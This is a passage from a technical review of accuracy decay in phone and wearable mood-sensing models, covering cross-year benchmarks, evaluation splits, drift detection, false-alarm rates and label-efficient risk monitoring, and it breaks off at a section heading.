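which here is 20 × 29 / 2 = 290 steps, or 0.19 standard deviations, on day 30 and day 200 alike. A 7-day baseline is worse, with a gap of only 80 steps. To reach the threshold with the 28-day baseline, he would have to lose 207 steps a day, and at that rate he would stop walking altogether in under six weeks.

In some applications the forgetting is intended. *Data Driven Authentication* (Kayacık, Just and colleagues, 2014) describes a phone lock that asks for a password when the phone's use looks unfamiliar. It updates the owner's profile every day, and for seven users the profile settled in 3 to 10 days. A lock should adapt quickly when its owner moves house, because the same person is still using the phone, but a mood screener with the same design would add the first week or two of a depressive episode to the person's normal profile.

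A fixed baseline, by contrast, does not adapt, so someone who gives up a walking commute to work from home would remain flagged indefinitely. A sensible arrangement uses the rolling baseline to find sudden changes and the fixed one to find slow ones, and restarts the fixed one only for a documented reason. After a device change, engineers can have some users wear the old and new devices together for a couple of weeks, estimate the difference between the readings, and convert the old baseline instead of discarding it.

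Restarting a person's baseline is risky if nobody checks how they are at the time. If a new watch arrives during a depressive episode and the baseline restarts that day, the episode is treated as normal and recovery later appears as a deviation. One questionnaire on the day of the reset would show whether the new baseline is healthy.

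## How much accuracy is lost across people, years and devices

Researchers have used two public datasets to measure the loss across yearly waves of data. GLOBEM holds the American student records behind the low-mood screener described earlier. EmoPhone holds phone, wristband and mood data from students at a Korean university between 2020 and 2022. In both, the best models did only slightly better than chance on a wave they had not been trained on.

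### Depressive symptoms in four student cohorts

When Xu and colleagues released the GLOBEM data in 2022, they also rebuilt 18 algorithms for detecting depressive symptoms and ran them all on the same records. Nine came from earlier sensing studies and nine were deep-learning methods meant to carry over to new settings. The four yearly cohorts had 155, 218, 137 and 195 students, and collecting every spring kept the season constant. The team scored every algorithm in four ways:

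- **Same students, later in the term:** train on the first 80% of each student's data in one year and test on the last 20%.
- **Held-out year:** train on three years and test on the fourth.
- **Before and after COVID-19:** train on 2018 and 2019 and test on 2020 and 2021, then swap the two sides.
- **Returning students:** take only the students who took part in more than one year, train on their data from one year and test on their data from the others.

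The table gives balanced accuracy (chance is 0.500) for four of the 18.

| Method | Same students, later in the term | Held-out year | Before and after COVID-19 | Returning students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent behaviour rules | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.494 |
| Breakpoints and slopes, one model per sensor | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Reorder (learns to put shuffled days back in order) | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
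| Logistic regression on location and screen use | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.565 |

The rule-based method, which members of the same team had designed, was the best of all 18 within a year and useless on a held-out year. Its score had probably begun to fall before that. A companion paper, *GLOBEM* by Xu, Liu and colleagues, reports that the method originally reached 81.8% accuracy on 138 students over 16 weeks. Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are not directly comparable, but the same paper also re-ran nine published methods on data from two universities, and their results were on average 18.9% lower than originally published.

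A good score within a year was a poor predictor of the score in another year. The logistic regression was among the weaker methods within a year, but it lost about two points on a held-out year and none on returning students.

The best score on the COVID-19 test was 0.528, lower than the best score on any other test. It is hard to tell how much the pandemic lowered it, because the models in that test trained on two years of data instead of three, and the highest score on an ordinary held-out year was only 0.547.

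The highest cross-year score was 0.573, from Reorder on returning students. The same method scored 0.626 on students it had trained on a few weeks earlier and 0.547 on a held-out year made up mostly of new people. This suggests that accuracy falls more with new people than with the passing of a year. The companion paper, which used only data from 2018 and 2019, reached the same conclusion. The evidence in GLOBEM is weak, though, because the standard deviation of Reorder's score on returning students was 0.030, larger than the 0.026 gap between that score and the one for the held-out year.

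Xu and colleagues tested how much the years differed by training a small random forest (ten shallow decision trees) to predict which year a student's daily features came from. It was right 91.1% of the time with data from 100 students and 84.2% with data from ten, against about 25% by guessing. Scaling each feature to the student's own range made the years harder to tell apart, but still possible to distinguish. The inputs clearly changed between years, but a classifier can identify the year from changes that don't make mood predictions less accurate. For example, the drop in daily steps after the 2020 lockdown would be enough to identify a year even if steps were unrelated to mood.

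Short sleep and night-time phone unlocking were still weakly linked to higher depression scores in all four years. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy to overfitting, meaning that the algorithms learned patterns specific to their own training data.

### Momentary mood in three yearly waves

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected labels far more densely. In the winters of 2020, 2021 and 2022, participants wore a Fitbit, ran a logging app on their own Android phones and answered several prompts a day for about four weeks. The dataset has 53,139 answers from 282 people, 14 of whom took part more than once. Four questions appeared in every wave: valence (how pleasant their mood was), arousal (how excited they felt), stress and task disturbance. The team labelled each answer "high" or "low" and ran 29 models on the sensor features.

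Each model was tested in three ways. The first test used answers from each person's first 30 days, with the first 60% for training and the last 20% for testing. The second tested the model on new people from the same wave. The third and hardest trained it on one or two waves and tested it on a different wave. The table gives the best AUROC for each question.

| Question | Same people, later in the month | New people, same wave | Held-out wave |
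| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Arousal | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| Valence | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Disturbance | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.537 |
| Mean | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.542 |

On average, the models beat chance by 0.098 for people in their training data, 0.068 for new people and 0.042 for a new wave, a loss of more than half the original margin.

"Later in the month" means one to two weeks after the training data ended, so 0.598 describes performance soon after training. The team chose the best of many models for each cell by its test score, so all the figures are slightly inflated. The first column also defines "high stress" differently from the other two. Its cut-off is the person's own median. In the other columns the cut-off is the median of everyone in the training data, so a model also has to detect whether a person tends to report more stress than other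 people. This difference may explain some of the drop from 0.598 to 0.568.

In a rough check using the detailed results, XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, scored about the same across a two-year gap as across a one-year gap. It averaged 0.533 over the four questions when trained on one wave and tested on the next, and 0.531 when trained on 2020 and tested on 2022. Training on a later wave and testing on an earlier one, which no deployment would do, gave 0.530. The loss seems to come from moving to a different wave, regardless of the size or direction of the gap. But these scores are so close to chance that a slow decay with age could easily go unseen.

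### What adaptation recovered

Twenty of the 29 models in *EmoPhone* were designed for changed conditions. Nine are trained to find patterns that hold for everybody in the training data. The other eleven also adapt to unlabelled sensor data from the new people or the new wave.

The adjusting methods averaged 0.571 on new people from the same wave, against 0.557 for ordinary models, but on a held-out wave they averaged 0.529, against 0.538. The best method on new people, which adjusts a network so that it confuses fewer classes on the unlabelled data, came 26th out of 28 on held-out waves, while XGBoost rose from 27th to 9th. A developer who chose the method that scored best on new people from the same month would have picked one of the worst for the following year.

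Zhang and colleagues compared each of the 20 methods with the strongest ordinary model in each test, making 755 comparisons. In 521 of them (69%) the difference was too small to tell which was better, in 221 the ordinary model was better, and in 13 the special method was. This count is somewhat unfair to the special methods, because each was compared with whichever ordinary model had turned out best. It is fairer to compare the best of each family. On held-out waves, the best special methods beat a plain neural network by about 0.008 AUROC, while the best tree-based model beat the same network by 0.014.

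The trees were also better calibrated. On held-out waves, XGBoost's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 4 to 5 percentage points on average, and the plain network's by 22 to 36. For a service that raises a flag above a fixed probability, this difference would matter much more than a change of 0.014 in AUROC.

More labelled data also helped. On a held-out wave, the best ordinary models averaged 0.534 when trained on one of the other two waves and 0.551 when trained on both. This gain is small too, but it is about twice what the special methods added to the plain network.

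### Did the link between sleep and mood change?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of concept shift by comparing how often participants with short, medium and long sleep reported high valence. In every sleep group, the 2021 participants reported it 20 to 25 percentage points more often than the 2022 participants. The team concludes that the relation between sleep and affect differs by wave, so a model trained on one wave cannot rely on it in another.

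A gap of similar size in all three groups means only that the 2021 students reported good moods more often however long they slept. They may have been happier, or used the scale differently. Such a gap would put a model's threshold in the wrong place, but its AUROC would hardly change because it would still rank people by sleep about as well as before. The gap also depends on where "high" begins. When the benchmark cut each wave near its own median, 23% of valence reports counted as high in 2021 and 27% in 2022, a small difference in the opposite direction.

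Sleep is an unreliable input here because the software infers it from overnight phone use, so someone who starts scrolling in bed appears to sleep less even if they don't. Stress answers were on a scale of −3 to +3 until 2022, when the scale changed to 0 to 6, so a difference between waves could come entirely from the new scale.

The evidence for differences between people is stronger. Within each wave, the relation between sensor data and mood varied most from person to person for calls and messages. For example, having few calls and messages may mean loneliness for one student and a productive day for another.

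### Why these losses cannot be put down to time

In both datasets, a new year brought several other changes with it.

| What changed | GLOBEM | EmoPhone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 208 of 705 student-years came from returning students | 14 of 282 people returned |
| Wristband | Newer Fitbit from the third year | Same Fitbit model throughout |
| Phone data | Participants' own phones | Participants' own phones; keystroke data and hourly uploads began in 2021, and the Wi-Fi log changed format in 2022 |
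| Questions | A substitute for the PHQ-4 in the first year | 8 questions, then 9, then 12; new scale for stress and disturbance in 2022 |
| Prompts | Weekly | 15 a day, then 12, then 10 |
| Outside events | Lockdown just before the third year | Different COVID-19 conditions each winter |

Some of these changes remove information. The EmoPhone software produced 8,037 features in 2020 and 10,581 in 2022, but only 4,890 exist in all three waves. The held-out-wave test could use only those, so a model tested on 2022 lacked more than half of that year's features. Part of the fall from 0.568 to 0.542 may come from the missing features.

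All three waves used the same Fitbit model, but heart rate and the other wristband measurements shifted more between 2021 and 2022 than any other group of features, typically by about half a standard deviation. New firmware, new people or new habits could each explain the shift.

Zhang and colleagues write that their held-out-wave test does not isolate the effect of time. A few participants appeared in both the training and test waves, which could have inflated the scores, but removing them from training changed the average AUROC by no more than 0.0022.

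GLOBEM's test on returning students comes closest to measuring the effect of time alone, because the people are the same. But their wristbands, their courses and the state of the pandemic could all have changed between springs. The test also includes only students who were willing to take part twice.

### How the choice of test data hides decay

A developer who tests on a random fifth of the labelled examples will see almost none of this loss, because the test examples come from the same people, weeks and devices as the training examples.

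The examples also overlap. In GLOBEM, each weekly label comes with the previous 28 days of features, so two neighbouring examples from one student share 21 days. In EmoPhone, the inputs include summaries of the day before, so all the prompts a person answers on one day share the same summaries. Under a random split, nearly every test example has a close copy in the training data, usually with a similar label, because mood seldom changes completely in a few hours.

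A model can do well on such a test by recognising people. Imagine a group in which half the students usually report low mood and half usually do not, and each student's weekly answer matches their usual state 80% of the time. Suppose a model learns nothing about mood but recognises the student from their features 46% of the time, as the classifier in GLOBEM did, and repeats that student's usual answer. When it mistakes one student for another, it is right half the time. Its balanced accuracy is

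0.46 × 0.80 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.64

which is better than most of the 18 algorithms managed within a year. On students it has never seen, it scores 0.50.

Splitting by time within each person, as both studies did, removes the worst of this because the model has to predict answers that come after its training data. But the model can still recognise people, and in GLOBEM each student's first test example shares three weeks of features with their last training example. A 28-day gap between training and test data would remove the overlap but use up four of the study's ten weeks. Testing on people left out of training prevents recognition, but the test data still come from the same weeks and devices. Only testing on a held-out wave exposes a model to everything that changes from year to year, all at once.

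A published accuracy is therefore of little use for planning a long deployment unless the paper describes how the data were split. A score from a random split cannot be used to estimate how accurate the model will be next year.

### A weak signal leaves little to restore

Maintenance can bring a model back to roughly the accuracy it had when it was new. With these models that is not very high.

This example assumes a fresh model with EmoPhone's average of 0.598 and a stale one at 0.542, each used to detect a condition that 10% of people have. It also assumes that the scores of people with and without the condition follow normal curves of equal width, and that the threshold is set to wrongly flag 20% of people without it. The fresh model then detects about 31 of every 100 people with the condition, and the stale one about 24. Perfect maintenance would detect seven more of them, but the model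 would still wrongly flag 180 of every 1,000 people overall. About 15% of the fresh model's flags would be correct, compared with 12% for the stale model and 10% for random flagging.

A person's earlier answers predicted their later ones better than sensor data did. Zhang and colleagues compared an XGBoost model trained on sensor data with a rule that averages what the same person reported over the previous 24 hours. Across the four questions, the mean AUROC was 0.62 for the XGBoost model and 0.72 for the rule. Using only the person's last answer also beat the XGBoost model on every question except arousal.

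If a service has to collect fresh answers from people to keep its sensing model accurate, it can often learn more about them from the answers than from the model. The model is most useful for people who do not answer and on days without a prompt, but nobody can check it in those cases. This argument against maintaining a sensing model is weaker if a few answers from some users are enough to update the model for everyone.

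Both benchmarks used precomputed features, and neither tested large models pretrained on raw sensor data. If such models were more accurate at the start, there would be more accuracy to lose and more reason to maintain them.

### Reports of stability and of transfer

Some studies report much smaller losses in accuracy. *AdaptStress* (Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm, 2026) forecasts stress for 16 adults in the Netherlands who wore a Garmin watch, and reports that its model does not degrade over time. The model was trained on 14 people at a time, tuned on one and tested on the one left out. Its forecasts for the following day correlated well with the actual scores and had smaller errors than those of six other models.

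The stability claim is based on the finding that forecasts for two people with about 90 days of data were as good as those for one person with over 180 days. This compares different people and does not track one model's error as it ages. It is also unclear where the 180 days of data came from, because the study protocol lasted 10 to 15 weeks, or at most 105 days. Even six months is short for judging accuracy over years.

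Another problem is that the model predicts Garmin's own stress score, which the company computes mainly from heart rate and heart-rate variability measured by the same watch that supplies the inputs. If an update changed how the watch processes heartbeats, inputs and target would change together, and the forecasts could stay accurate while both became less related to how the wearer feels. The study did not ask wearers how they felt. The result shows that a manufacturer's score is fairly predictable a day ahead. Three days ahead, with the same five days of history, the model's average error nearly doubled and was higher than that of all six competitors.

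The evidence on transfer between devices is better. In *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026) pretrained a model called StepFM on 141 million minutes of step counts from wrist-worn research monitors in an American health survey. They then used it to predict diseases in three other datasets with different hardware.

| Data | Device | Outcomes | Mean AUROC |
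| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American survey, 2011–2014 | Research monitor on the wrist | 21 | 0.732 |
| American survey, 2005–2006 | Research monitor on the waist | 19 | 0.684 |
| Swiss patients with multiple sclerosis | Fitbit | 2 | 0.777 |
| British cohort | ScanWatch | 8 | 0.682 |

The waist-worn monitor gives the fairest comparison, because 19 diseases appear in both American surveys. Across those diseases, StepFM averaged 0.735 with wrist data and 0.684 with waist data. Wu and colleagues treat this as a test of placement alone, but the people are different and the data are at least five years older, so the 0.05 drop has the same mixture of causes as the losses in GLOBEM and EmoPhone. For depression, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.664 and 0.660.

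The averages for the two watches are less informative because each combines very different scores. The Swiss average is the mean of 0.889 for disability and 0.664 for fatigue. In the British cohort, scores ranged from 0.478 for cognitive impairment, which is below chance, to 0.899 for depression in old age.

In every dataset, the team used that dataset's own labels to train the final step, which turns StepFM's output into a prediction. The results therefore show that one pretrained model can serve as a base for several devices if new labels are available each time, but not how a finished predictor would perform after its users changed watches, which is the usual case in a deployment. The outcomes were also mostly long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart failure, which change slowly and are strongly linked to how much people walk, so they should be easier to predict across devices than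 a mood that lasts an afternoon.

### A test that would isolate decay

To measure decay properly, researchers would freeze a model at release and test it, for example, three years later in several comparisons that each vary one factor.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What the gap measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same people in year 0 and in year 3 | People, device, questionnaire | Time, including changes in their lives |
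| Returning people and new recruits, both in year 3 | Year, device, questionnaire | New people |
| Old and new watch on the same person in the same weeks | People, year, questionnaire | The device |
| Old and new questionnaire in the same sitting | People, year, device | The questionnaire |
| Frozen model and a model retrained in year 3, on the same test data | All the data | What maintenance can recover |

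The first comparison should include only people whose data were not used to train the model. Otherwise the model's year 0 score includes any advantage from training on their data, and losing that advantage accounts for some of the apparent decay.

The last comparison, between the frozen model and one retrained on fresh labels, is most often missing. Suppose the frozen model's score falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If the retrained model scores 0.60 on the same test data, the frozen model was out of date and retraining fixes the problem. If the retrained model also scores 0.55, the task has become harder, perhaps because people now answer the questionnaire more carelessly, and retraining will not help. Both models should be trained on the same number of labels, or the comparison will partly reflect the difference in training set size.

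Keeping the same device and firmware for three years is difficult because the manufacturer may stop selling the watch or the firmware may update itself. Researchers can buy spare units at the start, turn off updates where the maker allows it, and store the rawest data available so that they can recompute old features with the old software. Participants are harder to keep than devices. Those who stay for three years probably have steadier lives than those who leave, so the first comparison is likely to understate the loss of accuracy among the people it is most important for a screener to find.

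The test also has to be large. If the true AUROC is near 0.60, half the people have the condition, and each person has one label, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 fall between two separate groups requires about 2,000 people per group, more than GLOBEM and EmoPhone recruited combined. Comparing two watches or two questionnaires on the same people requires fewer, because each person's peculiarities affect both scores and largely cancel out.

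## Detecting harmful drift with few labels

Engineers running a live service cannot recruit thousands of people to measure how much its accuracy has declined. They have daily sensor data and perhaps a few hundred true labels a month. With these they must check whether the data feed is intact, whether the inputs or scores have changed since release, and whether the error has risen. Software can do the first two checks without labels. However, drift is harmful only if the error rises, and that can happen while the feed is intact and the inputs look normal.

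There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in real services. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of the 78 included an evaluation in live production, and 45 included no formal evaluation. Researchers have tested the methods mainly on images, payment records and radio signals.

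### Is the data feed intact?

Data checks compare each day's data with fixed expectations. Naveed and colleagues list the usual properties to check, and each has a counterpart in a mood screener that runs on phones and wristbands.

| Check | What it covers | A fault it would catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema | Column names, types and units | An app update sends sleep in hours instead of minutes |
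| Completeness | The share of expected values that arrived | Phones stop sending location after users dismiss a permission request |
| Freshness | The age of the newest record | Uploads stall, and the screener keeps scoring last week's data |
| Training-serving skew | Whether the training program and the live program compute the same feature alike | The live program places "night" in the wrong time zone |

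Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that faults like these can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm. The checks are easy to run, and some give a definite answer. To check for training-serving skew, an engineer runs the training and serving programs on the same day of raw data, and any difference between the results is a fault. The completeness check, however, needs a threshold, so it can raise an alarm when students leave their wristbands at home over a long weekend.

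Data can pass all four checks and still be wrong. Fitbit's 2017 changes moved hours between deep and light sleep, but they need not have altered the format, units or upload times. Only a comparison with earlier values would reveal the shift.

### Have the inputs or scores changed?

The most common way to look for change is to compare each feature's recent values with its values at release. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of days had fewer than 4,000 steps at release and 50% do now, the gap is at least 0.20. With one recent value from each of 300 people and a large reference sample, any gap above about 0.08 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect this change.

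The Population Stability Index (PSI) sorts values into bins and compares the share in each:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that a common rule of thumb in finance, which treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, has no theoretical grounding or known error rate. Both weaknesses matter for a mood screener. In the earlier example, the share of people flagged rose from 17% to 24%, possibly because false positives had nearly doubled, but the PSI of the flags was only 0.03, far below the 0.2 threshold.

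With small samples the rule has the opposite problem and raises false alarms. If nothing has changed and 50 people's values are sorted into ten equal bins, PSI exceeds 0.2 by chance in about one check in three. With 200 people this almost never happens. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) also found frequent false alarms from PSI in simulations with fewer than about 200 samples.

Engineers can also test the model's scores instead of its inputs. This replaces thousands of tests with one and ignores features the model doesn't use. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared shift detectors on image data and found that tests on a classifier's output scores performed best overall. A popular alternative, training a second classifier to tell old data from new, did badly with 100 samples or fewer. But scores also change when more people really have low mood, which the screener is meant to detect.

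Some services buy activity recognition from a cloud provider, which may update its model at any time. In *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service*, Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues (2026) train an imitation of such a model from its inputs and outputs, use the imitation to find which features matter, and give changes in those features more weight. They also adjust how often the software checks for drift, which cut missed detections by about 9% compared with a fixed interval. However, they define real drift in terms of inputs and predictions, so a provider's model could become less accurate without meeting that definition if the same sensor patterns came to correspond to a different activity.

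Tests for changes in a model's inputs often raise alarms over harmless changes and miss harmful ones. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports an example from radio signals. An input-drift detector set to raise false alarms 5% of the time under the original conditions flagged 43% of the windows from a harmless new condition, but only 13% of those from one that severely degraded the model. A monitor that estimated the model's error and averaged over five windows caught 96% of the harmful cases and raised alarms on 8% of the harmless ones. Averaging made the drift detectors worse because it made the harmless changes easier to detect.

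*Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) reports a similar result for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and PSI. Both found shifts easily but did not detect drops in performance.

### How many false alarms to expect

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one check out of 20 when nothing has changed. The expected number of false alarms is users × features × checks × 0.05. The table is for a service with 300 users and 100 features, over 30 days in which nothing changes.

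| What the software tests | Tests in 30 days | False alarms at the 5% level | False alarms at the 0.1% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every feature of every user, daily | 900,000 | 45,000 | 900 |
| Every feature across all users, daily | 3,000 | 150 | 3 |
| Every feature across all users, four times | 400 | 20 | 0.4 |
| The model's score across all users, daily | 30 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Some sensing systems have far more than 100 features. The EmoPhone software produced 4,890 that existed in all three waves, and testing each one daily at the 5% level would raise about 245 false alarms a day on average. Features such as sleep and night-time phone use tend to move together, so the false alarms would cluster, with few on some days and hundreds on others.

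The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For the first row of the table, dividing 5% by 900,000 reduces the expected number of false alarms to about 0.05 for the whole month. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For the man in the earlier example, who walks 8,000 steps a day with a standard deviation of 1,500, an ordinary 5% test would detect a change of about 1,100 steps in his weekly average, while the corrected test would need a change of about 3,100. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found the same trade-off over simulated 30-day periods, and warns that engineers who receive too many alerts start to ignore or disable them.

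In a service with 100,000 users, a gap of 0.005 between two cumulative curves is statistically significant but almost certainly irrelevant. It therefore makes sense to log the results of feature tests for later diagnosis and alert someone only when the data feed breaks or the error has probably risen.

### Estimating the error without labels

The simplest way to estimate a model's error without labels is to use its confidence. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose a calibrated yes-or-no model answers for 100 people, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It should be right about 54 + 24 = 78 times, so its estimated error is 22%.

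Calibration measured at release may not hold after the data change. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 of them confident, with an estimated error of 22% based on its confidence. If night jobs make some of the confident answers wrong, so that only 70% of them are right, the model gets 42 of those 60 right and 24 of the other 40. Its real error is then 34%, but the estimate is still 22%. According to Solozobov, estimates of this type usually make a model look better than it is after concept shift. In his test on about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of label-free indicators caught every covariate shift he introduced, but none of the concept shifts that left the inputs unchanged.

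Calibration can degrade substantially in behavioural data. On EmoPhone's held-out waves, the plain neural network's probabilities were so poorly calibrated that an error estimate based on them would be nearly useless.

Calibrating each class separately is one improvement. A screener for a rare condition can look well calibrated overall because its confidence is accurate for the many healthy people, even though it is badly off for the few ill ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate class by class and combine several confidence scores, which lets them estimate AUC and other measures besides accuracy. They still have no new labels to check the calibration.

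A second approach reweights old labelled cases to resemble the new population. Suppose a screener was wrong for 30% of commuters and 15% of other students at release, and the share of commuters has since risen from 10% to 40%. Each old commuter case gets a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of two-thirds, which raises the estimated error from 16.5% to 21%. This estimate is correct if only the mix of students has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change came from, but a population change and a data fault can occur together.

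Confidence is also less useful for detecting drift when the model is weak. If a well-calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.6 and half the people have the condition, about three people in four receive a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 (assuming normally distributed scores). The model's confidence is then nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so it can give little warning that errors are increasing.

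### Tracking the error with true labels

True labels remove the need for these assumptions. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a procedure now usually called supervised risk monitoring. "Risk" here means the expected value of whatever error measure the engineers choose.

1. Before release, the engineers choose an error measure and a tolerance, for example five percentage points.
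2. They measure the error on labelled cases that played no part in training, and compute an upper bound on the true error at release.
3. After release, the software updates the average error since monitoring began as labels arrive, and computes a lower bound on its true value.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

With an upper bound U₀ at release, a lower bound L after t steps and a tolerance ε, the alarm rule is

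Lₜ > U₀ + ε

The lower bound has to stay reliable however often the service recomputes it. An ordinary 90% bound has a 10% chance of being wrong each time, so recomputing it after every label raises the chance that it will be wrong at some point. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary bound designed to fail 10% of the time soon exceeded that rate when they recomputed it continually up to 1,000 samples. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. Each bound is wider than an ordinary one, but engineers can check the bounds as often as they like.

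A developer who keeps back too few labelled cases at release will detect every later problem more slowly, because fewer labels widen the margin. A standard formula for the margin, √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), gives 3.9 percentage points for n = 1,000 labelled cases and 8.7 for 200, where δ = 0.05 is the permitted chance of error. Tighter bounds reduced the margin for 1,000 cases to about 2.5 points in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations.

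The procedure responds to errors, regardless of how large the change in the inputs looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a neural network for classifying handwritten digits on images distorted in several ways. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down, which hardly bothers a human reader, was the only distortion that consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance, even though others, such as a zigzag line drawn across the digit, are far more conspicuous.

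### Monitoring without labels after release

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, keep this alarm rule but replace the new labels with the model's uncertainty. They designed the method for models that adjust themselves during use from unlabelled data. For a plain count of errors, the lower bound on the new error is roughly

share of new cases that are uncertain − share of old cases that were uncertain but right

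Suppose that at release the model was uncertain about 20% of cases and right on half of those. If it is now uncertain about 35%, the bound gives an error rate of at least 35 − 10 = 25%. This assumes that the share of cases where the model is uncertain but right has risen since release by no more than the share of new cases where it is confident but wrong.

That assumption does not guarantee a reliable alarm for a mood screener. Winter may make the model uncertain about many more people whom it still judges correctly, which raises the bound without any harm. After a concept shift, the model may make more errors with full confidence. The assumption still holds in that case, but the bound stays too low to trigger an alarm. Checking the assumption requires labels, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge.

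Their method worked well on images. It raised an alarm within 25 steps under strong noise, and raised none on undisturbed images or on satellite images where the error rose gradually but stayed within the tolerance. However, the image model was much more accurate than current mood models, and its uncertainty estimates were more informative.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses both kinds of data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model guess the label of every case. These guesses are called synthetic labels. The software measures the deployed model's error against them on the unlabelled data, then uses the few truly labelled cases to correct for the guesses being wrong:

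estimated error = A + (B − C)

Here A is the error against synthetic labels on the unlabelled cases, B is the error against true labels on the labelled cases, and C is the error against synthetic labels on those same labelled cases. Written out for N unlabelled and n labelled cases, with f the deployed model, x and x′ labelled and unlabelled inputs, y a true label, s(·) the synthetic label for an input, and ℓ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

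(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x′), s(x′)) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), s(x))]

Suppose the screener disagrees with the synthetic labels on 15% of unlabelled cases, and 50 people also answer a questionnaire. For those 50, the screener disagrees with the questionnaire answers 12 times (24%) and with the synthetic labels eight times (16%). The synthetic labels therefore understate the screener's error rate by eight percentage points in this group, and adding that difference to the 15% gives an estimated error rate of 23%.

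The estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, because any systematic error in the synthetic labels appears in both A and C and cancels out. The estimate's precision does depend on the second model. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and a second model that is right for 44 of the 50 people, the standard error is 4.9 points, compared with 6.0 from the 50 labels alone. Adding about 26 labels would give the same improvement. If the second model is right for only 36 of the 50, the standard error rises to 7.5 points, which is worse than using the 50 labels alone.

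Zhang, Cai and colleagues deal with this by multiplying A and C by a weight, η, which the software recalculates from earlier steps. A weight of 0 leaves only the true labels. With an inaccurate second model, the adaptive version did about as well as supervised monitoring, while a fixed weight could do worse. This matters for mood, because no second model for it is right nine times in ten. Home activities are a more promising use, because a large recogniser that is too slow or costly to run all day could label a sample of the data.

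The deployed model can supply the synthetic labels itself, but only if the error measure takes account of the model's confidence. If the measure just counts wrong answers, the model's error against its own labels is always zero, and the unlabelled cases add no information.

### What the guarantee covers

Prediction-powered monitoring uses the same alarm rule as supervised monitoring but computes the two bounds from its own estimates. In the example, an estimate of 23% would not trigger an alarm. If the upper bound at release was 17.5% and the tolerance is five points, the lower bound must exceed 22.5% to trigger one, and with 50 labels it is about 15% at best.

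The guarantee limits the chance that the monitor will ever raise an alarm while the average error since monitoring began stays within the tolerance. It holds for any kind of drift and any number of checks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues set the limit at 25% in their main experiments, with 5% for the bound at release and 20% for the later ones. If a service ran a separate monitor for each of ten universities, and the monitors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 94%. Setting each monitor's limit at 2.5% would lower this maximum to 22%. The guarantee does not limit missed alarms or how late an alarm comes.

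It also requires at least one true label at each step, independent cases, and labelled and unlabelled cases from the same population. A behavioural deployment will usually break the last condition, since the people who answer prompts may differ from those who do not. Suppose 30% of users answer, and the correction of eight points is right for them. For the other 70%, who include more people with severe symptoms, the correction should be 25 points. The real error is then about 35%, but the monitor's estimate is 23%. If the model instead makes more errors on the people who answer than on everyone else, the monitor may raise false alarms more often than the guarantee allows.

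Repeated answers from one person are not independent either. If the errors on any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, four of that person's answers give about as much information as 1.6 answers from different people. A monitor that counts them as four independent answers will underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

In the image experiment, the monitored network classified photographs as the team added more and more noise to them. Each step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and a much deeper network trained on the same data supplied the synthetic labels. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and the monitor using only true labels did so at about step 800. The unlabelled method of Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm. Adding unlabelled data cut the delay by about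 a fifth, from roughly 200 steps to 160.

The gain was smaller when the team monitored a language model that answers questions. The error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The alarm came earlier when the second model was more accurate, at step 450 with the most accurate one and step 509 with the least accurate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also tested the method on radio signals, but not on behavioural data.

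### How long an alarm takes in weeks

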